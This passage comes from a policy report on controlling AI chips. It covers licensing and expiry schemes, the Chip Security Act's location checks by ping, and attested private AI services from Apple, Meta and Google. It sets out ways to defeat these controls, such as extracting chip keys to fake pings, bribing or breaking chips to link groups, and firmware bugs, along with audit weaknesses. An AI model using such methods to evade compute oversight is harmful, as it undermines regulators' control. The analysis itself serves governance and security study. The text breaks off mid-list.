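| --- | --- |
| Extract a separate key from each chip | 100,000 |
| Where the rule limits chips to groups of 1,000, break one chip in each group and use it to link the groups | 100 |
| Exploit a bug in the firmware that all the chips share | 1, then a copy for each chip |
| Steal the regulator's signing key and issue licences | None on the chips themselves |

The second row builds on a warning from O'Gara and colleagues that a few compromised chips could carry results between groups that are supposed to be separate. Training would run more slowly, but the attacker would not have to compromise most of the chips. Petrie suggests countering the last method by requiring signatures from several regulators, so that no single stolen key is enough.

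Expiry gives regulators a remedy that film studios lacked. Repairing a player can't undo the leak of a film, but a chip whose authorization expires needs repeated renewals to keep working. Petrie and colleagues propose that chips stop working unless their owners install new firmware, for example every three months. These updates would fix a newly discovered vulnerability on every chip whose firmware controls still worked, but not on chips whose controls attackers had already disabled.

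The owners are also different. Studios sold films to millions of households and could not visit them. A few large companies own most AI chips, and they have business licences, auditors and a great deal to lose. An inspector can visit a known data centre, count the chips and look for signs of tampering. Ansari therefore argues that a chip need not resist every attack if attacks leave traces. He compares this to nuclear inspections, which aim to detect cheating rather than make it physically impossible.

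A smuggler has no reason to fear leaving traces of tampering, because inspectors cannot reach the stolen chips. The CNAS report distinguishes attackers who want to avoid being caught from attackers who don't care, and predicts that defending against the second kind will require much stronger hardware. Export controls, which prompted these proposals, are therefore the use most comparable to DRM. A government has an easier task when it supervises companies on its own territory.

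Chip owners may also be far more capable than film pirates. Rohlf accepted that the iPhone's security processor had held up well, but expected anyone trying to defeat export controls to spend much more than people who unlock phones. Ansari thinks a state with a semiconductor laboratory could cut into a chip and rewire its circuits. Doing this to thousands of chips is implausible even for a state, so he worries more that an agent could plant a back door in every chip during design or manufacture.

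Finally, customers can avoid a restricted device by buying an unrestricted one. Rohlf warned that the scheme gives no protection unless every sufficiently powerful GPU includes it, and noted that China was investing heavily in its own chip industry. Factories are also producing growing numbers of chips without the mechanisms, and these chips will remain in use for years after any law changes.

### Nvidia's mining limiter and Intel's paid features

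For commercial reasons, chip companies have already sold hardware that restricts how its owners can use it. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for research proposals, cites Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining as evidence that ordinary hardware security can enforce such restrictions.

In 2021 cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers could not get them. Nvidia's RTX 3060, released that February, detected the calculations used to mine Ethereum and cut their speed by about half. In March Nvidia mistakenly published a test driver that removed the limit. It improved the limiter on later cards, but miners' programs recovered much of the lost speed within months, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that removed the limit from most of those cards. The limiter was no longer needed after Ethereum stopped using mining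 that September.

The attackers were businesses with ordinary computers, not states with laboratories, and they did not have to open any cards. Each bypass was a program that any miner could download, so the limiter failed in the way Rohlf feared for AI chips. It still restrained many miners for a year or more, which could be useful to a regulator. Petrie notes that a licence is simpler than Nvidia's limiter because it doesn't have to detect what the chip is calculating. Enforcing a rule that applies only to AI training would require detecting the training, and owners could disguise their work as the miners did.

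Intel's paid features are a closer match to a licence. About fifteen years ago, Intel sold an upgrade that unlocked more of its Pentium G6950 processor. It tried again with Intel On Demand for two generations of its Xeon server processors. Customers bought a digital licence to switch on features already built into the processor. According to TechSpot, these features included several accelerators and Software Guard Extensions, Intel's trusted execution environment.

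Advocates of chip licensing have used Intel's On Demand as a precedent. O'Gara and colleagues cite it as a licensing system already in commercial use, and Ansari repeats RAND's comparison and calls the product commercially viable. But by the time Ansari wrote, Intel had abandoned it. The company archived the project's code in November 2025, and HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* found no sign of it on the newer Xeon 6. TechRadar reported that cloud companies had refused to pay for functions already in the processors they had bought.

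Customers rejected the licences because they got nothing in return that they didn't think they already owned. Nothing suggests that the licences failed technically. Similar companies buy AI chips, and an operating licence would offer them even less, since it only lets them go on using the whole chip. The think tanks saw this problem. CNAS proposed that the US government promise chip firms easier access to foreign markets if they built the features in, and repeated the idea in a follow-up paper in December 2024. A buyer in a country that might otherwise get no chips could then find a restricted chip attractive, as film fans did with the protected DVD. A buyer in California would gain nothing, and would probably accept the mechanism only if it were legally required or very cheap.

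### Features that "need not be used immediately"

CNAS ended its summary by noting that once the most powerful chips contained the security features, "they need not be used immediately" but would be ready if a new danger appeared. O'Gara and colleagues likewise wanted to give governments tools that they could choose whether to use. Designing a chip and replacing the old ones takes years, so a government that waits for an emergency before starting will not have these tools in time.

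Anyone who distrusts the government will read the same remark as a warning. Adam Back had to infer later uses of the TPM from the companies' past conduct when he warned about them, but he would not need to do that with AI chips, because the proponents present the ability to add new rules as a main advantage.

Some of the suggested uses have little to do with safety. O'Gara and colleagues mention that the mechanisms could help chip companies enforce their terms of service. Nvidia, for example, forbids large-scale AI work on its cheaper gaming cards, but some customers do it anyway. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* explains that GPU makers benefit when such cards are bad at AI, because businesses then buy the expensive ones, and that Nvidia has already limited the AI performance of some cards. Chip companies could therefore use a meter that the public accepted as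 protection against dangerous models to maintain the price difference between the two kinds of card. Ross Anderson made much the same complaint about trusted computing and Microsoft Office.

Proponents first reply that the mechanisms belong only in data-centre chips. These made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, according to O'Gara and colleagues, so almost nobody would have a regulated chip at home. This differs from the TPM, which its makers wanted in every PC. However, CNAS left room for limited mechanisms on consumer GPUs if export controls were ever to cover them. The boundary therefore depends on rules that a government can change, and governments will face pressure to extend them if gaming cards become good enough to replace the restricted chips.

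They also promise no secret monitoring. In the scheme that CNAS prefers, the owner makes a claim about her work and the chip lets someone else check it, but the chip does not report to anyone without her knowledge. Petrie and colleagues add that chips which only verify claims, and enforce nothing, would give states no coercive power that they do not already have. This overlooks Schoen's argument about the secret ballot. A government can already order a company to describe its work, but the order becomes more powerful once the company can prove its answer, because the company can no longer protect itself by being vague. Petrie and colleagues accept that governments may compel owners to report.

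Limiting what the chips can report is a better safeguard. If they can report only that a model stayed below a threshold, officials cannot get any more information from them. But the limit is in the firmware, and the regular updates that fix security holes could also remove it.

David Dalrymple, who had the original idea for the flexible guarantees, wanted to restrict what any future update could do, so that no later government could add a duty to report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, concluded that this was probably not feasible, at least in early versions. Someone would have to define a "backdoor" in terms that a machine can test, and then write a permanent layer of firmware without mistakes. They also saw little guarantee that those with the power to set the rules would agree to limit that power.

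They suggest two alternatives. The first is a chip that can verify claims but enforces no rules and has no mechanism for forced updates. The chip itself could not impose new requirements on its owner, but it would still work for a smuggler, and an owner could keep firmware with a known security flaw. The second is to require several major states to approve every new rule. This would stop one government from using the chips for its own ends, but it would not protect an owner from a rule on which those governments agree.

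Shared control also differs greatly from the export controls that started the discussion, under which one government decides. A regulator that could withhold licences from exported AI chips could shut them down once their last licence expired, much as Anderson wrongly predicted would be possible with China's PCs. Ansari expects many countries to find this unacceptable even if the engineering succeeds. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI treaties, inspects nuclear plants with the consent of its member states and has no power to switch the plants off.

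## The US fight over tracking exported AI chips

In May 2025 two Republicans, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, introduced versions of the Chip Security Act, which would make *location verification* a condition of exporting advanced AI chips. Location verification means any method of checking that a chip is where its export licence says it should be. Eight House members from both parties backed the bill in response to reports that restricted chips were reaching China, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Most of those chips came from Nvidia. That month Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" of smuggling, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*.

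Others thought many chips were being smuggled. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an AI safety lobbying group, gives an estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Epoch AI, a research group, values the chips in that case at $2.5 billion.

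The original *Chip Security Act* (Huizenga, 2025) went further than tracking. It would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported chips. Exporters would have had to report credible signs that a chip had moved or that someone had tampered with it. Commerce would also have studied ways to check what chips were computing and to "modify the functionality" of smuggled ones, and then required whatever it judged appropriate. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor who has designed chips, told Reuters that he wanted to prevent chips without a proper licence from starting.

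### How a ping limits a chip's distance

The bill did not name a method, but many supporters favoured timing a signal. GPS is a poor choice because its signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre and attackers can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. With a trusted "landmark" server in Kuala Lumpur, a check could run as follows:

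1. The server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock, checks the signature and works out how far away the chip can be.

The rule for the last step is

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2

The division by two accounts for the signal's journey there and back. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 200,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,000 km. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds, and a 10-millisecond reply rules out Shenzhen.

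Replies take longer in practice than the formula predicts because cables do not run straight, routers add delays, and the chip needs time to sign. Each delay makes the chip seem farther away than it is. If a chip in Malaysia has a poor connection and answers in 30 milliseconds, the reply shows only that it is within 3,000 km, an area that includes Shenzhen. The server can repeat the test and use the fastest reply. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make a distant chip seem nearer, because no signal can travel faster than light.

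Radio links and some newer fibres carry signals faster than ordinary fibre does, at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second. A cautious regulator would use the vacuum speed.

| Round trip | Greatest distance at 200,000 km/s | Greatest distance at 300,000 km/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 ms | 30 km | 45 km |
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km |

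CAIS Action Fund says the method can place a chip within about 50 miles. Researchers at CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, put the best case at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A 20-mile range allows about a third of a millisecond for the whole exchange, so the landmark has to be close to the data centre. Telling Malaysia from China takes far less precision, but telling Hanoi from China is harder because the city is less than 200 km from the border.

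All of this depends on the chip's key staying secret. If a smuggler copies the key out of a chip, an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur can answer the pings while the chip works in Shenzhen. Forwarding the pings to Shenzhen would not work, because the trip takes too long. Each chip also needs its own key, as each TPM does.

A smuggler can also stop the chip from responding to pings. The chip will keep working, because the ping does not control it. The regulator then knows that the chip has stopped responding, but not whether it was smuggled, since it may be broken, switched off or in a data centre with no internet connection.

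### The H20 summons and Nvidia's reply

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said that American experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technology was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either technology. Foster had told Reuters in May that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's chips. This supported the case in Washington that the bill was practical, but Chinese officials could also read it as an admission that the chips could be tracked.

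China's complaint about tracking was less plausible than its complaint about a shutdown function. The US government had just agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, so a location check would have shown the chips in a country where they were allowed. A shutdown function would have been far more serious because it could have let Washington stop Chinese data centres at will. China also had an industrial motive, as it did when it acted against foreign TPMs in 2006. Its authorities later discouraged local companies from buying the H20, which left more of the market to Chinese chips.

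Nvidia denied the allegation and in August responded to both governments in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The post said that Nvidia's processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides the buyer shouldn't be driving. Nvidia accepted optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's "find my phone" feature, but objected to controls fixed in hardware. The post therefore gave reasons against remote shutdown but hardly any against a location check in software.

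### The Clipper comparison

Nvidia's main historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in 1993. The National Security Agency had designed it to encrypt telephone calls while leaving the government a way to listen. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy of that key. At the start of a call, the chip sent out a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the encrypted key for that call. Police with legal authority could collect both halves of the chip's key, use them to recover the call's key from the field, and decrypt the call.

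In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the receiving chip tested whether the field was genuine with a checksum of only 16 bits, which has 65,536 possible values. A caller could try invented fields until one passed, which took less than an hour on average. The call would then go through with strong encryption, but the police could not decrypt it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* mistakenly describes the flaw as giving outsiders access through the back door, when it let users lock the government out.

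Privacy groups campaigned against Clipper, and it also failed with customers. Only one commercial phone ever used it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. Americans could get encryption software without giving the government a key, and foreigners had little reason to buy a phone that the US government could tap.

CAIS Action Fund rejects the comparison with the Chip Security Act because a ping needs no new hardware and cannot read what a chip is computing, and because companies would run the process openly. These reasons answer part of Nvidia's argument well. The table separates the two kinds of control that Nvidia conflates.

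| Clipper's problem | Location check by ping | Shutdown switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The government could read private calls | Does not apply: the check shows a rough location | Does not apply directly, but the government could stop the work |
| Whoever stole the stored keys could abuse them | Applies weakly: a thief could learn where chips are | Applies strongly: a thief could turn off hospitals' or banks' chips |
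| Users could cheat the control | Applies: an extracted key gives a false location | Applies: an owner could disable the switch |
| Foreign buyers had reason to go elsewhere | Applies if a rival sells a comparable chip | Applies more strongly |

Blaze's discovery suggests that a location check may fail because owners learn to fool it, which would hurt the regulator but leave the owners no less secure. It is weaker evidence of a threat from hackers. But software that answers pings can have bugs of its own, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy worries that attackers might exploit these bugs to locate chips in military systems or disable them.

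### From a tracking rule to a choice of methods

By mid-July 2025, before China summoned Nvidia, the bill's drafters had begun to remove the parts that resembled a shutdown switch. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) shows that they struck out the studies of workload checks and of ways to modify smuggled chips, and added a clause about kill switches. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) linked the new urgency to the indictment a week earlier. In June, Huizenga offered a further version for the House defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

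| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First deadline | 180 days | One year, after a report to Congress |
| What must secure an exported chip | Location verification | Audits on site, a reliable company's statement that it still controls the chips, pings, or another method that Commerce accepts |
| Smuggled chips | Commerce studies ways to change how they work | No such study |
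| Stronger methods later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Waiver | None | Possible if the rules unduly burden US competitiveness and other conditions apply |

The June text of the bill says that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a kill switch or *geofencing*, which would stop a chip outside a permitted area. A later commerce secretary therefore could not cite the act as an order to impose either one. But the same provision preserves the department's other powers under export law, so it doesn't forbid a kill switch imposed under another authority. CAIS Action Fund overstates the text when it says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The difference matters little in practice for now, because the methods the bill names would find chips but could not stop them.

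Some people who want tighter control think the drafters conceded too much. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blogger who admits to having no legal training points out that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move things beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors also make surprise visits. Rehman calculates that stronger methods might not become compulsory until four years after the act passes, with two years for Commerce to study them and two more to require them. The June amendment loosened the text further by changing "includes" to "may include" in the provision that the final rule contain a duty to report chips whose whereabouts nobody can confirm.

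### CSET on cost and value

Supporters and opponents had mostly argued over whether location checks were possible, but in September 2026 CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* examined whether they would be worthwhile. It compared methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they were, and favored pings backed by physical inspections. Pings did better than inventory software, video inspections or having owners mail chips in, and they cost less than visiting every site when there are many chips.

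CSET called the cost "feasible but non-trivial". That is more cautious than the estimate in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), by the think tank IAPS, that a software-only scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. The government's share looks small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) expected the committee's bill to require ten more officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control agency within Commerce, at a total cost of $12 million by 2031. It also found that the bill's mandates would cost private firms less than the legal threshold of $214 million a year. But that finding leaves out most of what exporters would spend on tracking, because the relevant law does not count new conditions on an export licence as a mandate.

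CSET expected modest benefits: leads for investigators and higher costs for smugglers. A hypothetical example shows how useful those leads could be. Suppose a million chips are abroad, 20,000 of them smuggled, and no smuggled chip answers its pings. Of the other 980,000, 3 per cent also fail to answer because of faults or network trouble. There are then 49,400 silent chips, of which 29,400 are false alarms. An inspector who picks chips at random finds 2 smuggled ones in every hundred visits, while one who visits only silent chips finds about 40. Most owners of silent chips have still done nothing wrong, and a system that automatically penalized owners whose chips failed to answer would penalize them too.

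CSET thought the serious shortcomings of location tracking had received too little attention. One, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, is that a chip's location doesn't show who owns it. A chip in Singapore may belong to Google or to a shell company that trains models for a Chinese customer. Chinese firms can also rent chips over the internet without moving any.

CSET recommended letting companies try different methods before the bureau settles on any. It also wanted one body to remain responsible for each chip even if the chip changes hands, and an independent operator, certified by the bureau, to run the servers. Without an independent operator, the company that checks for smuggling may also be the one that profits from the sale.

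### Nvidia's software, from optional to required

Chip companies continued to say publicly that the technology was unproven. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the opposite. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relayed the interview.

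Foster is a cosponsor of the bill and had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But CAIS Action Fund had already quoted Nvidia as calling location verification in software "technically feasible to develop", and the company's products support Foster's account. In December 2025 Nvidia had announced what it described as "opt-in" software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that lets data centres monitor their chips. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in. The association's statement may still have been true, because a method can work on a few thousand chips without having been tested on millions.

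On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made the software mandatory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that rent out AI chips, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had described monitoring as a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in that region. The software combines server data with the delay in the servers' communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the estimated number smuggled in 2024 alone.

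Nvidia did not say when the rule would start or whether it applies to machines already in use. 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), a Chinese report, said the tool was not a built-in GPS tracker or a remote shutdown system. It added that Nvidia would keep sending people to customers' sites to check that the chips were there.

No law required any of this. Nvidia could still say that it had put no tracking hardware into its chips, but a neocloud that depends on those chips now has about as little choice about consenting to the check as a bank customer has about consenting to Play Integrity. Nvidia also runs the check itself, which is the conflict of interest that CSET wanted to avoid.

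### Who objects to what

Judging by its conduct, Nvidia can accept tracking if it chooses the method and its chips keep working. Its trade associations also fear that tracking will hurt sales. CAIS Action Fund replies that without tracking, the government will restrict exports to any country where smuggling is likely, which would cost American firms more. The June amendment gives this argument some support because it asks Commerce to recommend looser export rules for chips that have the mechanisms.

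Foreign buyers' views are harder to establish because most of the predictions about them come from sellers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned that extra components and power use would drive customers to Chinese suppliers. This was a reasonable concern about the 2025 bill, but it hardly applies to software pings, and the June text does not direct Commerce to require any physical change to a chip. Pings still face other difficulties, because some countries restrict the export of data and some data centres keep their machines off the internet. The amendment directs Commerce to take such data laws into account, and an isolated data centre could choose an audit instead of pings. Buyers who dislike any tracking have no comparable alternative as long as Chinese firms cannot meet world demand, which CAIS Action Fund says they cannot yet do.

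China objects both as a buyer of the chips and as the target of the export controls. Vietnam Star reported that Chinese officials had warned Nvidia against tracking features as well as back doors. No change to the tracking method will satisfy a government that opposes the export controls themselves. In July 2026 the Chinese embassy in Washington condemned the bill and two related ones as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

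Civil-liberties groups led the campaigns against Clipper and the Pentium III serial number but have had little visible part in this one, probably because the bill affects few of the people they represent. It covers chips for data centres, and the June text exempts any that are in the United States. The groups could still question how the bill handles location data. CAIS Action Fund says that this data would stay with companies unless a problem arose, but the amendment lets Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip, and demand the information from anyone in the supply chain. Rehman wants that record to be compulsory, so that governments can later use it to verify a treaty on AI.

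### Into the defence bill

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act every year for more than half a century, so sponsors of other legislation try to attach their bills to it. By July 2026 senators planned to include the Chip Security Act in the defence bill. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). Negotiations over a joint text followed.

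Nvidia's political position then weakened abruptly. Huang resigned in November over a relationship that had raised national security concerns, and later returned. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) links the scandal to Congress's new interest in chip controls. The bill's late support may therefore come more from anger at one company than from confidence in location checks.

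On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. At a hearing the same day, Huang acknowledged that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. As of 4 December the act was not yet law, and Congress had not released the final text, which Bloomberg expected within days.

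Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, already plans to go further. He told MIT Technology Review that in the new year he would introduce a bill to require operating licences for advanced GPUs. A system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. The Act's supporters have spent more than a year assuring buyers that tracking will not lead to a shutdown switch, but Foster's proposal is close to one.

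## AI services that attest to their users

While lawmakers have been trying to make AI chips report to a government, several AI companies have built services whose servers report to their users. Before a phone sends a private message to a model in a data centre, the server proves to the phone what software will handle the message. The company owns the hardware, and the user is the relying party, the role a bank or film studio had in the disputes over PCs.

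Apple announced such a service, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024 for requests that need a larger model than an iPhone or Mac can run. The model has to read a request to answer it, so Apple could not use end-to-end encryption, which stops a messaging company from reading the messages it carries. Other cloud companies promise not to keep or misuse the data. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how such a promise can be broken without any bad intent. An update might begin to log personal data, or an administrator backing up a server during an outage might copy some.

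### A request to Private Cloud Compute

Suppose that a user asks her iPhone to summarise a long letter from her doctor, and the phone needs the larger model.

1. *Publication.* Apple has entered the measurements of its server software in a public log. It can add entries but cannot remove one without detection.
2. *Start-up.* The server runs only code that Apple has signed, and measures that code. A separate security processor guards the key that decrypts requests, so that nobody can copy it.
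3. *Selection.* The phone contacts Apple through a relay run by another company, which hides its internet address. Apple's system offers it a small group of servers without knowing who is asking.
4. *Check.* The phone compares each server's attested measurements with the log and rejects any server that doesn't match.
5. *Encryption.* The phone encrypts the letter so that only the servers that passed the check can read it.
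6. *Deletion.* One server decrypts the letter, returns the summary and deletes both. Whenever it restarts, it also discards the key to its disk.

The servers have no remote login for administrators, even in an emergency, and only logs of a kind specified in advance can leave them.

The third step is meant to stop an attacker from singling out one person. Suppose Apple has 1,000 servers and each phone encrypts its request for 5 of them. Someone who takes over one server can read at most 0.5 per cent of requests and cannot choose whose. But a user who sends 100 requests has about a 39 per cent chance (1 − 0.995^100) of encrypting at least one of them for that server.

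Apple also avoids the long lists of acceptable software that held back attestation on PCs, because it chooses everything that runs on its own servers. The drawback is that Apple approves its own software. It could still approve a version that copied people's letters, but the log would make this hard to hide. Phones don't send data to a server running software that isn't in the log. Researchers can examine the logged versions, although Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software behind a new entry.

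### What researchers praised and what they found

The day after the announcement, the developer Simon Willison (2024) blogged that the details were "pretty extraordinary", and he was especially impressed that Apple had tried to enforce its promises technically. *PCC* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, judged the design excellent and far better than many existing ones, but pointed out that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, which limits what an attestation can guarantee to users. Outsiders would also struggle to audit hardware and software that Apple had built for itself. A recent flaw in Apple's graphics processors had let one program read another's output from a language model. Apple's promise to delete everything could hold only if it never trained models on the requests, because a trained model retains traces of its data.

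Apple answered part of this by giving researchers the server software and a tool for running it on a Mac. It publishes only some of the source code, so researchers have to study the rest as compiled programs. In July 2026, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* reported that one of the security firm's researchers had used the tool to find a serious flaw in the program that sets up a server as it starts. Apple paid him $150,000. The flawed program was part of Apple's genuine software, so checking its hash would not have revealed the flaw.

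A hash also cannot rule out that someone tampered with a server before it reached the data centre. To guard against this, Apple photographs the components in high resolution during manufacturing and has an outside observer monitor the checks on arrival. It has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the system that sets up the servers.

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation for any component that could leak user data relies on at least two roots of trust from independent suppliers, so a dishonest or compromised chip maker could not vouch for a false server on its own. Apple also records the Google hardware it uses in a ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering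 the next era of Confidential AI*, add that the two companies wrote an open-source version of the software that runs beneath Apple's. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

### Meta, Google and the chip makers

Meta announced a similar service for WhatsApp in April 2025, to summarise unread messages and suggest wording. In *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta promised that using it would be optional. The internet company Cloudflare keeps the log, so Meta cannot rewrite it alone. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), last updated in October 2026, eligible researchers can inspect the logged programs, but not the logged models or system prompts (the standing instructions that a model receives with each request). A researcher can therefore see from the hash that Meta has changed a prompt, but cannot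 read the new one.

Meta hired two firms to examine the system before launch. They reported 49 findings, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 of these and rates 8 as highly severe. One of the 8 was that nothing guaranteed an attestation was fresh. The bank's random number prevents this weakness in the example at the beginning, and phones running WhatsApp now send one too.

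Another finding was that Meta could recognise a user's requests despite the relay if it gave her phone a unique key for encrypting the messages it sent. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that Apple had prevented this by publishing the keys in its log. Meta now distributes the keys through a third party.

Meta fixed the flaws that had undermined WhatsApp's privacy. An attestation covers only what the designers thought to measure, and Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warned that "every unmeasured input and missing validation can become a vulnerability".

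Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025, and at first it gave users less to check. The phone relied on a key that a server could use only after Google's internal systems had verified the server's attestation. Google therefore both owned and verified the servers. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), an audit by the security firm NCC Group, found strong protection against a rogue employee. But Google could still expose the data if it decided to "as a whole organization", for example by authorising a modified server. The auditors thought some such power was unavoidable, since Google also designs the chips that run the models. Computing on encrypted data would in theory remove that power, but it is far too slow for AI.

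Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) offered hashes of the server programs, but Google only planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations. By September 2026 Google had published a tamper-proof record of the software and a new audit. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that phones would be able to check the software before sending data. Google also plans to let the service remember earlier conversations, in encrypted storage that only keys on the user's devices can open. This memory would make attestation more important, because a compromised server could read much of a person's history instead of a single request.

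| | Apple | Meta | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main chips | Apple's own; in Google's data centres, Intel's, Nvidia's and Google's | AMD's and Nvidia's | AMD's and Google's |
| Who verifies the server | The user's device | The user's device | At launch, Google's internal systems; device checks announced in 2026 |
| Who keeps the log | Apple | Cloudflare | Google |
| What outsiders can examine | All server programs and some source code | Programs, but not models or system prompts | At launch, hashes, with code open to hired auditors; a fuller record since September 2026 |

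Other companies are working on the same problem. TikTok has a counterpart called Private Verifiable Compute, which Sun presented in *Private AI* in 2026. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published research on *confidential inference*, which means running a model on data that the model's operator cannot read. AI labs have their own reason to want this, because the same isolation can protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft.

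All of these services depend on chip makers. A commenter quoted by InfoQ (2025) objected that a manufacturer holds the keys and could share access if a government compelled it to. The hardware also has known weaknesses. Meta acknowledges that AMD does not try to stop certain attacks that infer secrets from a processor's behaviour, and that data travels unencrypted between Nvidia GPUs of the generation Meta uses. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* (November 2026) reports that even Google, which makes its own processors, chose AMD's to accompany its first confidential AI chip. Google probably did so because its audited security software did not run on its own processors.

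### From private messages to safety rules

A server that can prove it keeps no logs could also prove that it runs a particular model or safety filter. A regulator might want such proof because a laboratory can test one version and sell another. A hospital might want to know that its supplier hasn't replaced a tested model with a cheaper one.

Some of the parts needed to prove to a regulator that a safeguard works already exist. Meta's log has separate entries for the language model, the system prompts and the thresholds for what Meta calls integrity checks. Anderson and colleagues describe a filter in Google's service that runs inside a protected environment and checks each answer against company policy. Both companies attest to these parts to keep messages private, not to give regulators this proof.

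The closest trial took place in August 2026, when Google DeepMind let outsiders test a Gemini model without seeing its weights or revealing their questions to Google. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and three other organisations took part. Normally, either the tester has to send its questions to the laboratory, which could train the next model on them, or the laboratory has to hand over its weights. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that both sides instead put their material into an attested environment on Google's cloud.

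The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, according to *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026). It was a small model from the previous year, so the pilot shows little about how well the method would work on a laboratory's largest model. Google also supplied the cloud, so a tester who distrusts Google has to rely on the attestation and on whoever has checked the software behind it.

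The pilot covered the test and not the service that customers use afterwards. A regulator could connect the two in this way:

1. The tester records the hash of the model's weights during the test.
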